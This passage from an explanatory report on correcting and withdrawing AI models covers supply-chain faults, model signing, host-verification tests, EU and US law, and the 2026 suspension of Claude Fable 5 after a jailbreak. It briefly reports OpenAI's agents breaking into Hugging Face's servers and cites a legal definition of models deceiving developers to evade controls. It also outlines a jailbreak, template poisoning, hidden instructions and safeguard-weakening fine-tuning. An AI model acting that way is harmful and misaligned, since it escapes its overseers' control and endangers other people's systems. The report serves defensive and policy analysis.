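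The developer can still publish a corrected version and a warning, and hosting sites can remove the faulty one. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but note that a developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. The developer may not learn of the fault at all. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models, and sharing warnings between companies. These methods might reveal a dangerous ability, but they probably would not reveal that a claims assistant misreads receipts.

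### One fault in five places

Suppose the claims assistant runs on an open-weight model instead of a hosted one. The developer's base model treats photographed receipts as missing evidence. A specialist company fine-tunes it on insurance documents, and a volunteer compresses the result so it fits on cheaper machines. The software firm builds the assistant on the compressed copy, and the insurer runs it on its own servers.

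| Where the fault is | Who has to act | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer | Retrain the model, then publish new weights and a warning |
| Fine-tuned version | The specialist company | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights |
| Compressed version | The volunteer | Compress the new version and test it for the old fault |
| Assistant | The software firm | Test the whole assistant with the new model and release it |
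| Installed copy | The insurer | Install the release and reassess the rejected claims |

The developer's correction reaches the insurer only if the other four all act. If each has an independent 80% chance of acting, the chance that all four do is about 41% (0.8⁴). The delays also add up. If the four need three weeks, one week, six weeks and two weeks, the insurer gets the correction twelve weeks after the developer publishes it.

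A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it can inherit the base model's faults, but it does not change when the developer later corrects the base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models do.

### A flagged model and its 24 derivatives

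*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces real faults through such chains. Many older model files use the pickle format, which can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. An attacker who has tampered with the file may be able to take over the computer that loads it. A newer format, Safetensors, stores the weights without commands.

By January 2026, a security company's database had flagged 16,977 models on Hugging Face for this and other dangers. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of them in public code, across 5,040 projects. Excluding models made for testing, the most widely used was lxyuan/distilbert-student, a text sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 online applications, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models.

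Anyone who has the weights can correct this fault without retraining by saving them in the newer format, but only 4 of the 24 derivatives used that format. The warnings stayed with the original model, where users of a derivative had little reason to look. Five projects also distributed the model inside ready-to-run software packages, which would still contain it even if Hugging Face removed the original.

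These numbers don't show that anyone exploited the flaw, and a flagged file does no harm until a program loads it. Still, if most derivatives lack a correction that takes minutes, one that takes weeks of retraining will probably reach even fewer.

### Finding the affected products

Unlike Fiat Chrysler, which had a list of the cars with a faulty radio, the developer of an open-weight model has no list of the products that contain it. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product, could help. CycloneDX, a standard for such lists, has a version for machine learning, as Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. If the software firm kept such a list for every product, it could find all its assistants with the faulty base model in a single search. It would still have to test them, as investigators had to examine how each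 carmaker had installed its Harman radios.

The list is only useful if it names the right base model. On Hugging Face, base model information is optional and nobody verifies it, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that undocumented base models and scattered registries were the most serious obstacles to tracing a model's origin for both publishers and users.

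Some of the missing information may be recoverable from the models themselves. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on, and models fine-tuned from it should keep some of that improvement. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses this idea to infer family trees of models. A hosting site could use the method to check publishers' claims. The method would be harder to apply to a commercial product whose maker keeps its model private.

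### Withdrawing a dataset and a model

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The dataset consists of links to more than 5 billion images with their captions. The investigation found 1,008 suspect links.

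LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the problem from the press only a day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months.

In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset without 2,236 suspect links, many of them probably dead. People with an old copy could compare it with the new list and delete any entries that were missing from the new one. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison did not reveal which links were illegal. The correction was well designed, but LAION could not reach the old copies and depended on their holders to apply it.

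Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of these "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The same month, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, describing this as a "planned deprecation" of models that had not been actively maintained.

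Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained easy to find after Runway withdrew it. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers an archival copy uploaded by another user, and its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a mirror with no connection to Runway. Apple's converted version for its own devices, *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, also stayed online. In May 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reported over 3 million monthly downloads of the model from Hugging Face. The number of users was probably much lower, because automated systems can download the same file many times, but the withdrawal clearly did not end the model's use.

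Users can also move models between sites. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804 such models there. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that about 5,000 models deleted from Civitai then appeared on Hugging Face, many under generic names such as "Test model". If the two counts are comparable, most of the models did not move to Hugging Face, so the ban may have made them harder to find even though it could not eliminate them.

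### Deletion on the company's word

A regulator can order a company to delete a model, but it is hard to check that no copy survives. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo-storage app to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. In 2023, the FTC reached a similar settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that held the material to delete it.

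Both orders relied on the companies to confirm the deletion in statements sworn under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution discourages lying, but an executive can honestly swear to a deletion without knowing about an employee's old backup. The developer of an open-weight model could truthfully swear that it had deleted all its own copies while thousands of others remained in use.

### Models on phones and other devices

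A phone maker can do more than the publisher of an open-weight model, because it can send a corrected model in a software update. But owners may postpone the update, lack the storage space for it or have a phone that the maker no longer supports. Suppose a faulty model is on 50 million phones. If the correction spread as well as Tesla's Autosteer update, which reached nearly 90% of cars in the first reported quarter, more than 5 million phones would still have the fault.

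The maker could also build in a remote switch to turn off the faulty feature, so owners would not have to install anything separately. The switch would not work while a phone is offline, and being able to run offline is a main attraction of these models.

Apps can contain their own models. If an app includes a copy of Apple's converted Stable Diffusion, an update to the phone's operating system will not replace that copy. The app's developer has to release a new version, and the phone's owner has to install it.

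### What a signature on a model covers

Anyone who downloads a corrected model needs to know that it really comes from the developer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models. As *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains, the signature covers a hash of each file in the model's folder. A publisher can sign with its own long-term key or use Sigstore, a signing system described in *Sentry* (2025), as follows:

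1. The publisher's software calculates the hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account.
3. The software signs the list, and Sigstore records the signature and the signer's identity in a public log.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log.

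The user also has to know which account belongs to the developer.

The chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue under this specification, but in 2026 users still had to check the signatures manually when they downloaded a model. Many developers may not check at all, in which case the signatures don't help them. Nguyen and colleagues analysed code from 817 projects that used flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. These developers may be less careful than most.

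*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some of a model's files, such as the weights. An attacker can then change other files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the templates that format a user's request, without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this attack.

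Many people run a compressed copy of the model made by a third party, and the developer's signature does not cover that file. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the developer's weights. To prove that, someone has to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression reliably. They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information alone reproduced none of the main four-bit files, but after they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem, and a developer could avoid it by publishing and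 signing its own compressed versions.

As with any signed file, a model can have a valid signature even if it is unsafe or its developer has withdrawn it. Uptane's expiry dates help cars reject old files, but the signature on a withdrawn model can remain valid indefinitely.

### Which version is a host running?

The customer of a hosted model has no file to check, and a customer who pins a version relies on the host to honour the choice. The customer can still compare answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test that takes answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the host and a trusted copy, and calculates whether they differ more than chance would explain.

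Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheaper test. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. For each of the n tokens that appeared, they calculated its average log probability in an earlier period (a) and a later one (b). They then averaged the differences:

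S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To see whether S was unusually large, they shuffled the replies between the two periods many times and recalculated S each time. If shuffling rarely produces an S that large, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

They checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software, so the causes remained unknown. Hourly checks of one endpoint cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 method.

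*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model changes that uses only the text of the answers. The researchers chose this approach because only 23% of the endpoints they reached through one large gateway returned probabilities. The test searches for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the weights can then change the answer. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

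These two tests detect changes over time, but a host may have served the wrong model from the start. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Most of these services had anonymous operators, so the result is weak evidence about established cloud companies.

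When a company hosts an open-weight model, its customers can check its answers against the published weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences in the host's settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. When a host replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the other three. A customer that tested the worst-affected honest host every week would get three or four false alarms a year (52 × 0.069 ≈ 3.6), so an alarm doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the host for an explanation.

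Such a test could help a customer check whether a host has installed a correction. If the developer has published the corrected weights, the customer can compare the host's answers with answers generated from those weights. With a closed model, the customer may detect that something changed on the promised day but cannot tell whether it was the promised correction.

### Repair without the developer

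Users can repair an open-weight model themselves when its developer will not. The software firm could fine-tune its own copy on photographed receipts without asking the developer or sending it the insurer's customer data. The firm could also keep using an old version for as long as it liked, whereas customers of a hosted model must switch when the provider retires their version.

This independence is most valuable when the developer has closed or lost interest. Unlike Fisker's customers, who depended on the company's servers, someone with a copy of an abandoned open-weight model can keep running it and, with enough skill and computing power, correct it.

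The firm's repair would reach only its own products unless it published the new weights and others adopted them. Casper and colleagues also warn that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the firm would have to test the safeguards as well as how the model handles receipts. Other users have deliberately fine-tuned open-weight text models to weaken their safeguards, and have published thousands of these models.

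A developer cannot take back a release, so it has good reason to look harder for faults beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the training data so that users would find it harder to restore the missing knowledge. For more ordinary faults, Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, with limited access before the weights become public. A few months of hosted use by insurers might have exposed the receipt fault while the developer could still correct it for everyone at once.

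## Who has a legal duty to correct an AI system?

A developer that can correct its model may have no legal duty to do so. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must repair it free of charge, but no law puts the same duty on AI developers in general. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its rules on correction cover only certain uses, and most of those rules did not yet apply in late 2026. Two other EU laws deal with security flaws and compensation for injuries. California and New York have passed laws on reporting severe incidents.

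### The provider's duty under the AI Act

The main duty, in Article 20 of the Act, concerns high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't comply with the EU AI Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it (stop supplying it), disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

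The duty applies only when a fault breaches the Act, and not every fault does. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider could argue that a system with a 2% error rate still complies. Article 20 also doesn't rank the four responses, so a provider that cannot repair its system can comply by switching it off. The article therefore gives more assurance that a non-compliant system will be stopped than that it will be corrected.

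The home insurer's claims assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for people's life or health cover, which excludes both home insurance and claims handling.

Suppose, however, that the insurer also sells health cover and uses the same assistant to calculate premiums from applicants' medical documents. The assistant treats photographed documents as missing, as it did with receipts, and quotes higher prices to applicants who submit them. This use would be high-risk, and Article 20 would require the provider to act if the fault put the system in breach of the Act.

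### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, including health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

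Systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design.

The exemption for older systems could discourage thorough repairs. A provider that adds a sentence to the prompt probably keeps the exemption, but one that replaces the model to remove the fault properly may have changed the design significantly, and would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The exemption would be safer if changes made only to correct a fault did not end it.

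One rule in the Act that mentions correction has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores reports of misuse therefore risks breaking the law.

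The ban applies to open-source systems too. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't cover high-risk systems or banned practices. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. For a developer that cannot reach copies it has released, this might mean publishing a safer version and a warning.

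### Importers, distributors and deployers

Under *Article 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a distributor that has reason to think it has sold a non-compliant high-risk system must correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that the provider, the importer or another responsible company does so. Allowing another company to act is realistic because a distributor can stop selling a system but usually cannot rewrite it.

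The importer has a weaker duty. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, it must hold back a system that it has sufficient reason to consider non-compliant, report risks and cooperate with authorities. The article does not expressly require it to correct a system after sale. This gap is odd because the importer brings in systems from providers outside the EU, who may be harder for customers and authorities to reach.

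Under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend use of an AI system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the distributor and the authority. If the deployer controls the system's logs, it must keep them for at least six months, which would help an insurer find the applicants it had overcharged.

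Insurers and other financial institutions that follow the governance rules in EU financial law count as having met "the monitoring obligation" in Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act. The same paragraph contains the duty to suspend, so an insurer might argue that the exception covers both duties. The narrower reading is more convincing, because the exception mentions only monitoring, and monitoring a system is different from switching it off.

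Each of these companies has a duty that roughly fits what it can do. The insurer can suspend use of the system, the distributor can stop selling it, and the provider can usually change something about it. The duty fits less well when a company becomes the provider of a system it did not build.

### How a firm becomes the provider of someone else's system

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a firm becomes the provider of an existing system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification is a change not foreseen in the original assessment that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

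In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few job applications through ChatGPT. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if people check every result. It would then have to correct, withdraw or disable a system whose weights and code it has never seen.

The rule can also burden a deployer that tries to fix a fault itself. Suppose the health insurer fine-tunes the premium assistant on photographed documents because its supplier is slow to act. If this is a substantial modification, the insurer becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. It doesn't run this risk if it only suspends the assistant.

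Different rules apply to a firm that modifies a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the assistant. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the firm as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a given model, computing power grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 10,000 claim files of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

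Hardly any customer would cross this threshold. Hacker and Holweg want to combine a computing threshold with a check on whether the change creates or increases risks, because a small amount of training can do great harm. They imagine a firm that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If that firm doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to assess the result, since the original developer may not know the modified model exists.

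Even a firm that becomes a model's provider takes on mainly documentation duties. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Only their providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which do not include errors such as a misread receipt, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures.

### Can the new provider carry out a correction?

The 2026 amendments require the original provider of a high-risk system to give a new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". If the original provider refuses, authorities will be able to fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

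Article 25 doesn't mention weights or training data. It also protects trade secrets, so an original provider could offer a test account and refuse everything else.

| How the firm became the provider | What it may hold | What it can do about a fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Put its name on a finished system | Only a login | Disable the system or press its supplier |
| Used a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose | Its own prompts | Change the prompts or stop |
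| Fine-tuned a hosted model | Its examples and access to a tuning service | Fine-tune again, while the service exists |
| Fine-tuned an open-weight model | The weights, but seldom the training data | Fine-tune or edit the weights, then retest |

A firm that has a model's weights but not its training data can still train the model further on its own examples. However, it cannot check whether the original data caused the fault or repeat the original training. A firm without the weights depends on its supplier for any repair to the model itself.

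The original provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the software firm's terms restrict the assistant to home claims and the insurer uses it to price health cover anyway, the insurer becomes the provider, and the software firm does not have to give it documents or access under this rule. People applying for health cover then depend on a provider that can only switch the assistant off, even though it was the insurer that was careless.

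A separate duty requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a model or tool for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. A software firm could argue that this includes help with corrections under Article 20. The model's developer could reply that the firm can comply by disabling its assistant, so the developer does not have to retrain anything. The contract should settle this before a fault appears, for example by stating how quickly the developer must investigate.

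People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt from this duty, so the volunteer behind the shop's refund connector has no such duty to the agent's vendor. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the developer of a popular open-weight model could need written agreements with thousands of firms that downloaded it, many of them unknown to the developer. This seems workable only through standard terms that each firm accepts when it downloads the model.

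*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software and compliance teams on an imagined recruitment system that uses an outside supplier's model without further training. The paper concludes that the firm that builds the system is responsible for its final compliance, but may lack the technical information to demonstrate it before and after the system goes into use. Without that information, the firm would also find it hard to show that a correction had worked.

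Much of this may not apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 20 would not require its vendor to stop the overpayments.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act contains a more direct duty to repair, but only for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, such as a smart speaker, an AI app on a phone or an agent installed on a computer. It largely excludes cars, medical devices and aircraft, which have their own rules.

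The law generally does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because it is a service and not a product. Servers count as part of a product if the product needs them to perform a function and the manufacturer either designed their software or is responsible for its design. A phone app's own servers would therefore count, but a hosted model that the app's maker rents from another company probably would not. Downloadable weights are harder to classify, since the law defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. The law covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially, though it places some lighter duties on organisations that support such projects.

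The law applies in stages, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. It must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. It must also tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take themselves. These reporting duties also cover older products.

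From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. This support must last at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. Suppose the agent's vendor finds that the refund connector lets strangers run commands on the shop's computer. If the vendor's agent is a product under this law, the vendor must tell the volunteer and share any fix, and must protect its own product even if the volunteer does nothing. This would also help the next vendor, which no rule did in the overpayments case.

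The overpayments would not trigger the duty, because they did not result from an attack. The duty might apply if an attacker hid instructions in a claim file. There is no complete remedy for hidden instructions yet, so the manufacturer would have a duty to deal with a vulnerability that it could only reduce.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not negligent, but it doesn't require anyone to correct a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including software run on a remote server. A hosted model can therefore fall under this directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover it.

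A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11, it loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, such as a software update or the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". Safety is broader than security, so this wording could cover a failure to correct a dangerous error that no attacker caused.

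Suppose an update makes an AI heating controller switch off the boiler during frost, and a family's pipes burst. The maker cannot defend itself by pointing out that the controller worked when the family bought it. If the maker had known of the fault and left it uncorrected for months, it would be liable for that too. But if it had sent a correction and the family had chosen not to install it, the installation would be outside the maker's control.

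The preamble states that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. Still, a manufacturer that can update its product has a financial reason to do so, because it may otherwise have to pay for the damage.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same changes should make a firm the new provider under the AI Act and the new manufacturer under the directive. This would be simpler, but the directive lets the modifying firm avoid liability if it proves that the defect is in a part it did not change.

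The source of a fault in a fine-tuned model is difficult to prove, because fine-tuning may change weights throughout the model. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base version so that investigators can run the same test on both. If both versions misread photographed documents, for example, the fault probably came from the base model's developer. If only the fine-tuned version does, the firm that fine-tuned it is more likely to be the source.

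The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and must use the older national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if the assistant rejects a customer's valid insurance claim, the directive doesn't entitle the customer to compensation for the rejection.

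### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

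The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury. It also includes a model's deception of its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so that intrusion would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

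New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles the Californian law, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

Neither law requires the developer to correct the model after an incident. But California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical incidents, and it can penalise them for not following it. A developer that promised corrections in its framework would have a legal reason to make them, but each developer decides how much to promise.

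### The claims assistant under these rules

| Source of the duty | Who would have it | Does it cover the receipt fault? | Could that party repair the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Software firm | No, handling home claims is not a listed use | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Insurer | No, for the same reason | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm, if it sells a product | No, the fault is not a vulnerability | No |
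| Product Liability Directive | Software firm, perhaps the model's developer | No, the loss is purely financial | Only the developer |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Model's developer, if its model is large enough | No, the harm is too small | Yes |
| Insurance policy | Insurer | Yes, it must pay valid claims | No |

The model's developer can repair the fault, but none of these laws requires it to. The insurer must pay valid claims no matter which company's software rejected them, but it has no way to repair the model.

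If the assistant priced health cover after December 2027, the software firm would have a duty under Article 20 and could meet part of it by changing the prompt. If that did not work, the firm would have to disable the feature or rely on its contract with the developer. The insurer would have to suspend the assistant if the wrong prices endangered applicants' fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against people with a disability.

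Home insurance customers have remedies too, but only for their own claims. If the assistant rejects a claim without meaningful human involvement, EU data protection law generally entitles the customer to have a person review the decision. A court can also order the insurer to pay. Neither remedy changes the assistant, which may reject the next photographed receipt in the same way.

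## Who can order an AI system withdrawn, and who decides when it returns?

A company with a legal duty to correct its AI system is usually the first to judge whether the system needs correcting. A public authority that disagrees may itself want to stop the system. In June 2026, the US government stopped two of Anthropic's newest models and decided when they could return.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

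Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers that block potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who use it to defend against cyberattacks.

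At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Export controls normally restrict who abroad may obtain sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

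Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. If the home insurer's claims assistant had run on Fable 5, the insurer would have lost it that evening without notice.

### Was the bypass dangerous enough?

Perez notes that the government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

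The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses, so applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

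Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible, which the government could not have known three days after the release. An authority may reasonably stop a system first and investigate afterwards. But the directive was poorly suited to the risk, because an American attacker could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. It also took a defensive tool away from Anthropic's partners by covering Mythos 5, even though the report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

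Outside experts also criticised the government's reported demands. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that White House officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable 5 impossible to bypass. Security experts considered this technically impossible. Park's summary calls for some caution because it wrongly describes Fable 5 as unreleased.

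### The correction and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the correction inconveniences legitimate users too.

The classifier blocks attempts to exploit the weakness but does not remove it. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, an attacker would gain little from repeated attempts.

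The models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer because Anthropic still had to re-enable access there.

### Who set the condition for return?

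The government decided when to lift the controls, but no published standard specified what Anthropic had to achieve. Anthropic reports the 99% figure as a test result, not as a threshold the government required, and does not say how many attempts it tested. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", so their favourable verdict covers the safeguards in place when the government stopped the model as well as the new classifier.

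Whatever White House officials first wanted, the condition for the return cannot have been a complete absence of bypasses, because Anthropic still says this is probably impossible. When it announced the return, the company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for testing. It did not say whether any of these promises had been a condition.

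According to Perez, an executive order on advanced AI signed earlier that June provided no legal basis for the directive, and its section on access to models before release expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. The government could therefore influence when both companies released their models, even though no law set out the test they had to pass.

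### A common scale for bypasses

Anthropic began drafting such a test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned, with a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers rate a bypass on four questions:

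- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many different attacks does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

They add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick remedy or the bypass becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the first score is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.

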